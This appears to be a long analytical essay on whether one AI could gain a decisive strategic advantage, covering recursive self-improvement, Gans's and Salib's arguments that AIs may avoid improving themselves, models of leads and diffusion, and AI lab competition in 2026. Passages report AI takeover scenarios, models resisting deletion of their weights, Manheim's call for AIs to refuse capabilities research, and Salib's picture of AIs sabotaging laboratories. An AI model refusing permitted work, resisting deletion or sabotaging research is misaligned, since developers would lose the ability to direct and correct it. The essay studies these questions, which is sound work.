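After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. It would do no better than guessing if every sequence of tosses were equally likely, but it soon adapts to a coin with any bias. People are even more general, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. So a method can be general enough to matter even if it wouldn't work in every imaginable universe.

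Yudkowsky answers the point about clever people by saying that even Einstein had an ordinary human brain, not one 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different mind could do. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human, although people had built up knowledge of the game over centuries. This is strong evidence that one system can sometimes outdo a whole civilisation's work on a problem. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. An AI trying to cure diseases or run a country has no perfect simulation to practise on.

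Yudkowsky responds to the argument about linear progress by pointing out that the world economy has grown exponentially. This is a fair reply to the claim that feedback never produces exponential growth. But it gives little support to his view that one system will win, because that growth came from billions of people trading and sharing ideas, which is how Hanson expects AI to improve too.

Yudkowsky concedes that science has advanced roughly linearly in recent times, but he mostly blames human institutions. He also accepts that bottlenecks would greatly limit the gain from faster thinking. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use the same computers, he guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. He doesn't show how he calculated this. Even if the figure is several times too high, a lead of a few months would equal years of ordinary research.

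### How high the ceiling is

Both sides accept that self-improvement has a limit. MIRI replies that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light, and that its growth would stop when it ran out of atoms and usable energy. Yudkowsky objects only to the inference that anything with a limit must be harmless. He gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still too great for a fireproof suit to protect against.

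An AI could also become formidable without improving its own design. Hall considered a program with human-level intelligence and supposed that computers of the same price became 1,000 times faster over ten years. The program could then read a book in a second and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

An AI needs only a finite lead over its opponents to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so it does not need unlimited self-improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that no AI can be more than a million times as capable as the rest of the world is today, and that being a thousand times as capable as its opponents would be enough to take control. An AI could then take control long before it reached the limit.

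## The argument that an AI would choose not to improve itself

An AI that could improve itself enough to take control might still choose not to improve itself. The usual reason for expecting it to do so, given in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that you can probably get more of whatever you want by becoming smarter. But an improved AI would be more powerful than the original and might want something else. The economist Joshua Gans and the law professor Peter Salib think an AI would therefore have the same reason to fear its successor as people have to fear AI.

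### Gans's paperclip AI

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from Bostrom's story of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that turns the whole Earth into them. He puts this AI in a model economy where the strong take from the weak. The AI begins with no strength or resources.

In the first version of the model, the AI can buy strength directly. People's strengths run from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s owns f(s). Reaching strength y costs the AI c(y) and lets it take everything that weaker people own. It chooses y to leave as much as possible for paperclips:

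∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose that people own 100 units in total, spread evenly, and that the AI uses c(y) = 40y² units to reach strength y. At strength 0.5, it has used 10 units and takes 50, which leaves it with 40. At full strength, it has used 40 units and takes all 100, which leaves it with 60. Each increase in strength gains the AI more than it uses, so the AI goes to full strength and takes everything.

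Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. This gives the paperclip AI a control problem, which Gans defines as a case where the offspring has different interests from its creator, is stronger than its creator, and wants more than its creator and everyone no stronger than its creator own in total. A power specialist would use any resources it seized to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, whereas it could make some by staying weak, so it never switches the specialist on.

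The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI won't build a power specialist either, since it would lose out in the same way. All these AIs can therefore get resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that they can't make humans worse off. That conclusion is too strong, because an AI that bought a lot of steel would raise the price of steel for everyone else. The model also rules out only seizing resources, so a paperclip AI with very good research AIs might still come to own nearly everything by growing faster than the rest of the economy.

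The result depends on what Gans assumes about goals, foresight and control. He assumes that the specialist wants power for its own sake, which guarantees a conflict with its creator. He also assumes that the paperclip AI knows how to improve itself and foresees everything that would follow, but can't control anything stronger than itself. Gans considers a specialist whose goal is to collect resources for the paperclip AI and then stop. He argues that it might not stop, because it couldn't switch itself back on and there would always be some chance that its creator needed more power. This is plausible for an AI that tries to eliminate all doubt, but one that accepts some doubt might hand over the resources and shut down.

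Gans leaves open whether an AI could instead change itself and stay committed to its original goals. If it could, the first version of the model would apply again and the AI would take everything.

He also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose an AI expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is, while a successor that shared its goal would make a trillion. If it cares only about the average number of paperclips, it should build the successor whenever the chance of success is better than one in a million. An AI that valued each extra paperclip less than the one before would want better odds.

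### Salib's three claims

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the offspring having narrow goals. He first posted the paper in May 2023, and Lawfare published it a year later. The Institute for Law & AI put a copy online in August 2026, but the text is still from May 2024 and its most advanced example is GPT-4, so it isn't a response to more recent AI.

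Salib first claims that a capable AI has reason to fear its improved version. If a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the new AI may take apart the computers its creator runs on. Giving both AIs the same goal may not prevent this, because if each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, they compete for metal and the stronger one wins.

The first AI could tie both itself and its successor to a single shared score. Salib thinks this could fail too, because AIs often learn goals that are only correlated with what their training rewards. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. Similarly, training that rewards paperclips might teach an AI to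 value bending metal. A successor might find that casting works better and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI also couldn't easily copy its own learned goal into the successor, because it would have to find that goal among billions of numbers and understand it.

An AI that edits its own code has the same problem. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib pointed out that if the AI's goals changed, the new version would want to keep them and wouldn't change back. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise draws no deep distinction between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals unchanged. These points fill part of the gap that Gans left, though they don't show that an AI couldn't solve the problem.

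*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives this argument some mathematical support. In its model, an agent that makes imperfect choices can drift from its original goal exponentially fast as it modifies itself, although incomplete knowledge alone doesn't cause this. Even if each rewrite had a 99 percent chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the formal results on preserving goals concern idealised agents, and it remains an open question how well systems based on language models would preserve their goals over many updates.

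Salib's second claim is that an AI will probably face this problem before it can solve it. He considers three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning an improved version, which means ensuring that the new version shares the original's goals. An AI could gain these abilities in any of six orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to humans at first sight |
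|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

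He thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better AI might act differently, and knowing this is nearly enough for it to see the risk. It must also be able to do advanced research. Alignment seems even harder, because most ways of building a more capable AI don't produce an aligned one. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, but few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

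Salib adds that if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI. The orderings that look most dangerous would then be less worrying.

He predicts that progress will level off for a while once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have a say in it. Progress has continued, but people still decide whether to build the next model, so this is only a weak test of the prediction.

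Salib's third claim is that AIs could agree not to improve themselves even if competition pushed each of them to do so. They might show one another their code, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be very few AIs capable of self-improvement, at least at first.

### Improvements that leave goals alone

Some of Salib's first readers replied that an AI could become much more powerful without risking its goals by running faster, getting more hardware or making more copies of itself. The program in Hall's example, which does a lifetime of intellectual work in two weeks, requires only faster computers.

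Salib doubts that these changes are as safe as they look. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy of it would be a rival. A mind running much faster might also behave differently, because it would face different problems and opportunities. To get better hardware, the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

But an AI could rent computers without building a factory, and it could delete each copy after a short task, before the copy's aims had much time to change. Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues showed that copies can make different choices from a single agent, but copies don't have to agree perfectly to be useful. This reply seriously weakens Salib's case, because an AI that avoided every risky redesign could still build a large lead.

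### Solving the problem for itself

An AI might also find it easier than people do to align a successor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that an AI may be better than people at interpreting another AI's mind, since the two might think in the same language. Each generation would also have to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. The essay therefore argues that trustworthy AIs could keep their successors trustworthy. But if the method worked for any goal, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could also use it to align its successors.

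So an AI could solve alignment for itself without solving it for humans. Salib hopes the pause would give people time to find a solution first, but they would be racing an AI that might think faster and run many copies of itself.

An AI with a simple goal might need the shortest pause before improving itself, because it may be easier to check that a successor has the goal of making paperclips than that it respects everything people care about. Caution would then delay AIs with humane goals more than others. The advantage of a simple goal is uncertain, because even a goal that can be written in one line may be hard to locate in a neural network.

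### AIs that don't look ahead

Refusing to build a successor takes foresight and some concern for the future. An AI asked to speed up a piece of training code may do so without considering what the code will eventually produce.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak evidence for it in both. One tested 16 models in crises where harmful action was the only way to protect their goals. In the other, self-preservation became much less common when researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Salib's argument requires models to take precautions against distant threats, and neither study tested whether they do.

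A model's attitude to its successor may also depend on what it counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to describe "I" in different ways, for example as a file of weights or as a whole family of models. Although the training text expressed no preferences, the versions that identified with their weights became, on average, 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. But they accepted shutdown 74 percent of the time if an identical copy would take over the work.

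In another scenario, the models had control over a successor. The original models left it to the operator 96 percent of the time, while some of the retrained versions made it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent of cases. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that training can affect whether an AI treats a successor as a threat, a continuation of itself or a matter for others to decide.

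### Developers who go ahead anyway

People can improve an AI regardless of what it prefers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so it posed little threat to that AI, but the example shows how readily current systems do such work when asked.

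In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges future AIs to refuse such work. He argues that they would be building their own replacements rather than improving themselves, and that companies would then discard them. He concedes that a company could punish refusal or keep retraining a model until it complied.

To prevent this, Salib imagines AIs sabotaging human research by corrupting data, adding bugs and damaging hardware. An AI that could do this to every laboratory would already be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, because it could stop any rival from emerging. A commenter on *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* expects that AIs would succeed in refusing mostly where they had already taken over. An AI that fears stronger AIs could therefore have a motive to seize control at its present level of capability. The post describes a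 more peaceful possibility, in which AIs persuade people to agree to a pause.

### What competition does to restraint

An AI that waits to improve itself may lose to one that doesn't. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. His players could be companies or countries, but the same reasoning applies to AIs. A player that starts gains 1, and the process does expected damage r to both players. If both start, the damage may be 2r, or it may stay at r because the second process makes things no worse.

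| Expected damage r | If the damage adds up | If it doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

With r at 3/4 and damage that adds up, the players face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by starting, whether or not the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. With r at 3/2 and damage that doesn't add up, a player who expects the other to wait should also wait. But if the other starts, a player who waits loses 3/2, while one who also starts loses only 1/2. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where if one lights candles, the other may as well light some too.

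The AIs Salib describes could therefore all understand the danger and still improve themselves, because each expects the others to. One of Manheim's readers described a tabletop exercise in which the AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to be able to control the results. This is anecdotal evidence that AIs might hold back, but it is weak because people play the AIs in such exercises.

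### Restraint and the economy of AIs

Hanson thinks an AI that tried to dominate would fail because it depends on others who are improving too, while Gans and Salib think an AI might not try. One AI's restraint prevents dominance only if every other AI capable of dominating also holds back or is stopped. If 100 AIs each had an independent 99 percent chance of holding back, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 63 percent. Copies of one model would probably make the same decision, so the number of different models matters more than the number of copies.

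If only some AIs hold back from improving themselves, one AI could become more likely to dominate. Hanson's economy stays balanced because the leader's rivals keep improving. Suppose ten AIs are equally capable, and nine pause to work on alignment while the tenth doubles its capability every year. After three years, the tenth, which was the least concerned about how improvement might change it, is eight times as capable as each of the others.

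## Whether an early lead would grow or close

An AI eight times as capable as each of its rivals may not stay that far ahead. The rivals could copy its methods or make the same discoveries themselves. They could also fall further behind if being ahead helps the leader improve faster.

### The arithmetic of leads

A lead in months converts into a ratio of capability. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead on the same path is

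2^(L/D)

times as capable as its rival. A three-month lead is a ratio of about 1.2 if capability doubles once a year, 2 if it doubles every three months, and 8 if it doubles every month.

As long as both projects keep doubling at the same steady pace, the lead stays the same in months and as a ratio. If growth speeds up as AIs become more capable, the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader, but three months now contain more doublings. The ratio therefore grows even though the leader has done nothing to hold its rival back.

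A leader with 10 percent of the world's resources is one-ninth the size of everyone else combined. To control 99 percent, it would have to become 99 times their size. That is an 891-fold increase in relative size, or nearly ten doublings. These doublings can be slow even when the leader grows very fast, because everyone else is growing too. If the leader's resources double every four months and everyone else's every six, its relative size doubles only once a year, and it would have to keep up that difference for almost ten years.

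### Adding diffusion

The leader's rivals won't grow only by their own efforts, because they can also buy, copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows. A simple model includes both. Let R be the leader's capability divided by its rivals' capability. Let g be how much faster the leader grows by its own efforts, and let d be the rate at which the rivals close the gap through diffusion. Then

dR/dt = R × (g − d(R − 1))

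The further ahead the leader is, the more its rivals can learn from it. Eventually their catching up cancels the leader's faster growth, and the ratio settles at

R = 1 + g/d

This is an illustration, and nobody has measured g or d for AI. It does show how much the outcome depends on diffusion.

| | Leaky world | Secretive world |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's extra growth, g, per year | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rate of closing the gap, d, per year | 1 | 0.1 |
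| Time for diffusion alone to halve the gap | 8 months | 7 years |
| Ratio at which the lead settles | 1.5 | 21 |

In the secretive world without diffusion, the leader's capability relative to its rivals' would grow more than sevenfold every year, without limit. With even very slow diffusion, its lead would level off at 21 times their capability, though that might be plenty for a decisive strategic advantage. If resources were proportional to capability and the rivals were everyone else combined, the leader would have about 95 percent of the total. For it to hold 99 percent, g would have to be 98 times as large as d.

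In the model, g is constant. A leader might instead grow faster the further ahead it gets, as people who expect an intelligence explosion usually imagine.

### How explosive growth could be

A fixed lead in months becomes an unlimited ratio only if doubling times can keep shrinking towards zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord examines whether they could. He starts with an equation that economists often use:

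dA/dt = kA^r

A is capability, k sets the speed, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord calls this singular growth. He isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity, since something would stop the process first, but the equation might describe a long period of growth before that.

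Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, A eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date. The usual equation excludes this case, because any r above 1 gives a singularity.

Ord thinks the usual equation is misleading because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AIs improve in cycles. Someone designs a change, trains or modifies a model, and uses the better model to design the next change. If a cycle takes at least a day, a year contains at most 365 of them, and 365 finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

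Singular growth therefore requires the time per cycle to approach zero fast enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Cycles lasting a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, would all be over within one year. Cycles lasting a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, also approach zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they never produce a singularity. Ord takes another example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

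Real improvement cycles probably have a minimum length. Ord estimates that an AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AIs took over the research, continue at a fast exponential rate once the cycles couldn't get much shorter, and finally level off.

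That sequence limits how much a leader can gain from a head start. Suppose two projects stay three months apart while the doubling time falls from a year to a month.

| Phase | Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Human-paced research | 12 months | 1.2 |
| AIs take over the research | Falls from 12 months to 1 | Rises from 1.2 to 8 |
| Machine-paced research | 1 month | 8 |
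| Levelling off | Lengthens again | Falls back towards 1 |

If growth were singular, the ratio would go to infinity. If each doubling takes at least a month, the ratio can't exceed 8, and it shrinks once the leader runs out of improvements to make. The leader would have to use its advantage before then or turn it into something that lasts.

Even so, the advantage could be dangerous. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, without an intelligence explosion, would produce a decade of ordinary progress each year. A six-month lead would then equal a five-year lead at the ordinary pace.

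### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He assumed that progress would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. So a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have taken over. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over at 30 percent or more.

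In this argument, the leader can stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, while each rival has only the public discoveries and its own secrets. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaking abroad, but Kokotajlo expects one company to keep secrets better than a whole economy. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

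Part of his arithmetic overstated the lead. He supposed that leaks would cut the leader's advantage to six months, which he equated to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally.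 The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which is a three-year lead. Suppose also that taking over requires a 30-year lead, or 3,000 discoveries. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead is enough, but three years of progress now means 3,000 discoveries. The leader's 300 now amount to a lead of less than four months, and it still needs another 2,700. How long it takes to get those depends on how fast everyone is moving and how much of the research the leader does itself.

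| Speed of progress | Leader makes 10 percent of discoveries | Leader makes 30 percent of discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 27 years | 9 years |
| 100 times faster | 2.7 years | 11 months |

These figures favour the leader because they assume that it never leaks anything and that nobody else makes the same discoveries. Kokotajlo guesses that a corporation doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. By these figures, that guess is plausible if progress is close to 100 times faster, but not if it is 10 times faster.

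One reader of the review suggested that spying and leaking might not speed up as much as research does, because they depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but he wasn't sure it would offset the effect he had missed.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Countries start with far more resources than any AI project. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

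Growth might accelerate once AIs and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. For example, two trading blocs that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output might grow at 6 and 4 percent a year at first, and each bloc's growth rate would rise as its output grew.

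| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes after year 10, as the larger bloc's doublings get shorter. A doubling that starts at year 15 takes ten months, one that starts at year 16 takes four months, and one that starts at year 16.5 takes one month. If physical limits stopped growth from getting that fast, the larger bloc would stay well short of total dominance. Ord's point about the length of a cycle applies here too, since factories and robots take time to build.

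Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise in US output relative to everyone else's would bring the US share to about 70 percent.

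Hanson's objection that nobody is self-sufficient is also somewhat weaker at this scale. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country that had produced most of the world's output would still do so afterwards, and if its economy were doubling every few months, it would soon recover. It could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop to get better terms.

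Forethought finds diffusion a much stronger objection. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Forethought thinks even this made such models much easier for others to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its answers. And most of the world's factories are outside the United States. An American AI might earn money by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales, and Forethought thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

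A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to leak much less once AIs replace human researchers, because no person would know the important ones and no human spy could join the research team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument is fairly persuasive for research methods, which can stay inside a data centre. It is much weaker for robots and chips, which foreigners could buy and take apart.

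A single company would have to grow more to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that one company gains a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before a rival caught up, its physical capital would have to double every month. Forethought estimates that such capital would at first double about once a year. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else's capital stopped growing. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible than it had first thought, because the company's AI might already be far beyond human level when the company started building.

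A temporary lead could also become permanent, even if progress later levels off. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest of the Sun's energy, and it claimed 90 percent of that energy, other countries could later match its technology without ever matching its resources.

### The race in late 2026

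All of these arguments depend on how large AI leads are and how long they last. The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, if one lab is three months ahead of another, its models have time horizons 1.8 times as long. If it is a year ahead, they are ten times as long.

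But task length doesn't measure power, since an AI that can do a 40-hour programming job doesn't have twice the money, factories or influence of one that can do a 20-hour job. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord adds that a model's time horizon could go to infinity if it stopped failing at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

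Public rankings suggest that leads at the top are short. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on October 28, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Artificial Analysis then ranked it first, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). By November 18, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. Wealth alone isn't enough to keep up, however. Meta is rich, but its Muse Wonder scored 44 on the index in November, when Fable 5.2 scored 65.

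The size of a gap also depends on the test, and models that score about the same on benchmarks can differ more in useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that the two models roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when Epoch's staff graded both by hand on tasks from their own jobs.

Computing power is easier to hoard than ideas, because two companies can't use the same chip at the same time. Yet the biggest data centre doesn't guarantee the best model. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest data centre in operation in September. In November, the International Business Times UK reported that Musk had admitted xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is only modest evidence, because one data centre isn't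 a company's whole supply of computing power. A lead in chips also fades quite fast. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates how much computing power each quarter's chip sales add. If that amount keeps doubling every nine months, roughly half of all the AI computing power ever sold will always be less than nine months old. A leader would have to keep outspending everyone else to keep its share.

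Revenue could let it do that. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, in the spring of 2026, that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. More revenue buys more computing, which can produce better models and more revenue. If those growth rates lasted, Anthropic's revenue would rise roughly threefold relative to OpenAI's every year. But Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast once it earned most of the industry's revenue.

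Companies also have better models than the ones they sell, so a public ranking may miss the real leader. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models and had finished training the first in July. By early November that model was about four months old, which at METR's doubling time amounts to a factor of about 2.2. Anthropic would have had a lead of that size only if its rivals had released everything they had, but OpenAI also had an unreleased model in October, which wrote hundreds of mathematics papers.

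### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year.

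Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that is right, and if the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without its AI. Using AI would then make its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This is much less than the staff's own impressions suggest. The Indian Express reports that people using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such ratings are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Large individual gains can also fail to carry over to the work as a whole. One reader discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher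 at METR, worked through a case in which researchers spend half their time on coding and need everything else they do in fixed proportion to it. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output.

A doubling at one company can still create a large lead if its rivals don't speed up. After one year, the company would have gained an extra year of progress at the old pace. If its rivals also doubled their speed, it would have gained nothing on them. METR studied only Anthropic, so we can't tell from its report which is happening. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9 times the old rate for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it includes all developers' models. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the others, but METR suggests that earlier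 scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or that the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Anthropic also tried to slow diffusion. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the dangers worse, and that the details were also commercially sensitive. Kokotajlo had predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet"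 about their methods in this way.

Other researchers work on self-improvement openly. The magazine Foom reported that academic and corporate researchers were planning a workshop on it at a leading AI conference in April 2026, and expected more than 500 people to attend. A lab that hides its own methods can still use what these researchers publish, so their openness helps the leader as well as its rivals.

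### Parallel discovery

Secrecy can't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. For example, Aaronson reported AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open for decades. Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released its own soon after.

The two labs must have had AIs of roughly similar ability, at least for this problem, because a lab that was years behind in this kind of reasoning could hardly have produced a proof so soon after the other. The timing may exaggerate how close they were, since a lab that hears of a rival's result can hurry to release its own, and even a rumour that a problem is solvable helps researchers see where to look. But a proof that a computer can check is hard to fake or to finish in a rush, so the second lab's AI must already have had some version of the ability.

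The example also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that AI progress might contain cliffs, single discoveries worth so much that one lab would win even if everything else were shared. A cliff gives the leader less of an advantage if its rival reaches the same one within days. The example is good evidence about mathematics, where both labs were working on well-known problems with clear answers. A trick for training better models might be harder to find independently, because nobody outside the lab would know it existed. In the diffusion model, rediscovery keeps d above some minimum even if labs keep their discoveries secret, but nobody knows how high that minimum is for AI research.

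### The old predictions, scored

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky included predictions about how easily AI progress would spread. The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed their exchanges from 2008 to 2013 and scored the predictions that events had tested.

| Yudkowsky's position, which Hanson disputed | Who did better, according to the essay |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
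| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky |
| AIs won't easily be able to exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little if an AI has the right design | Too unclear to call |

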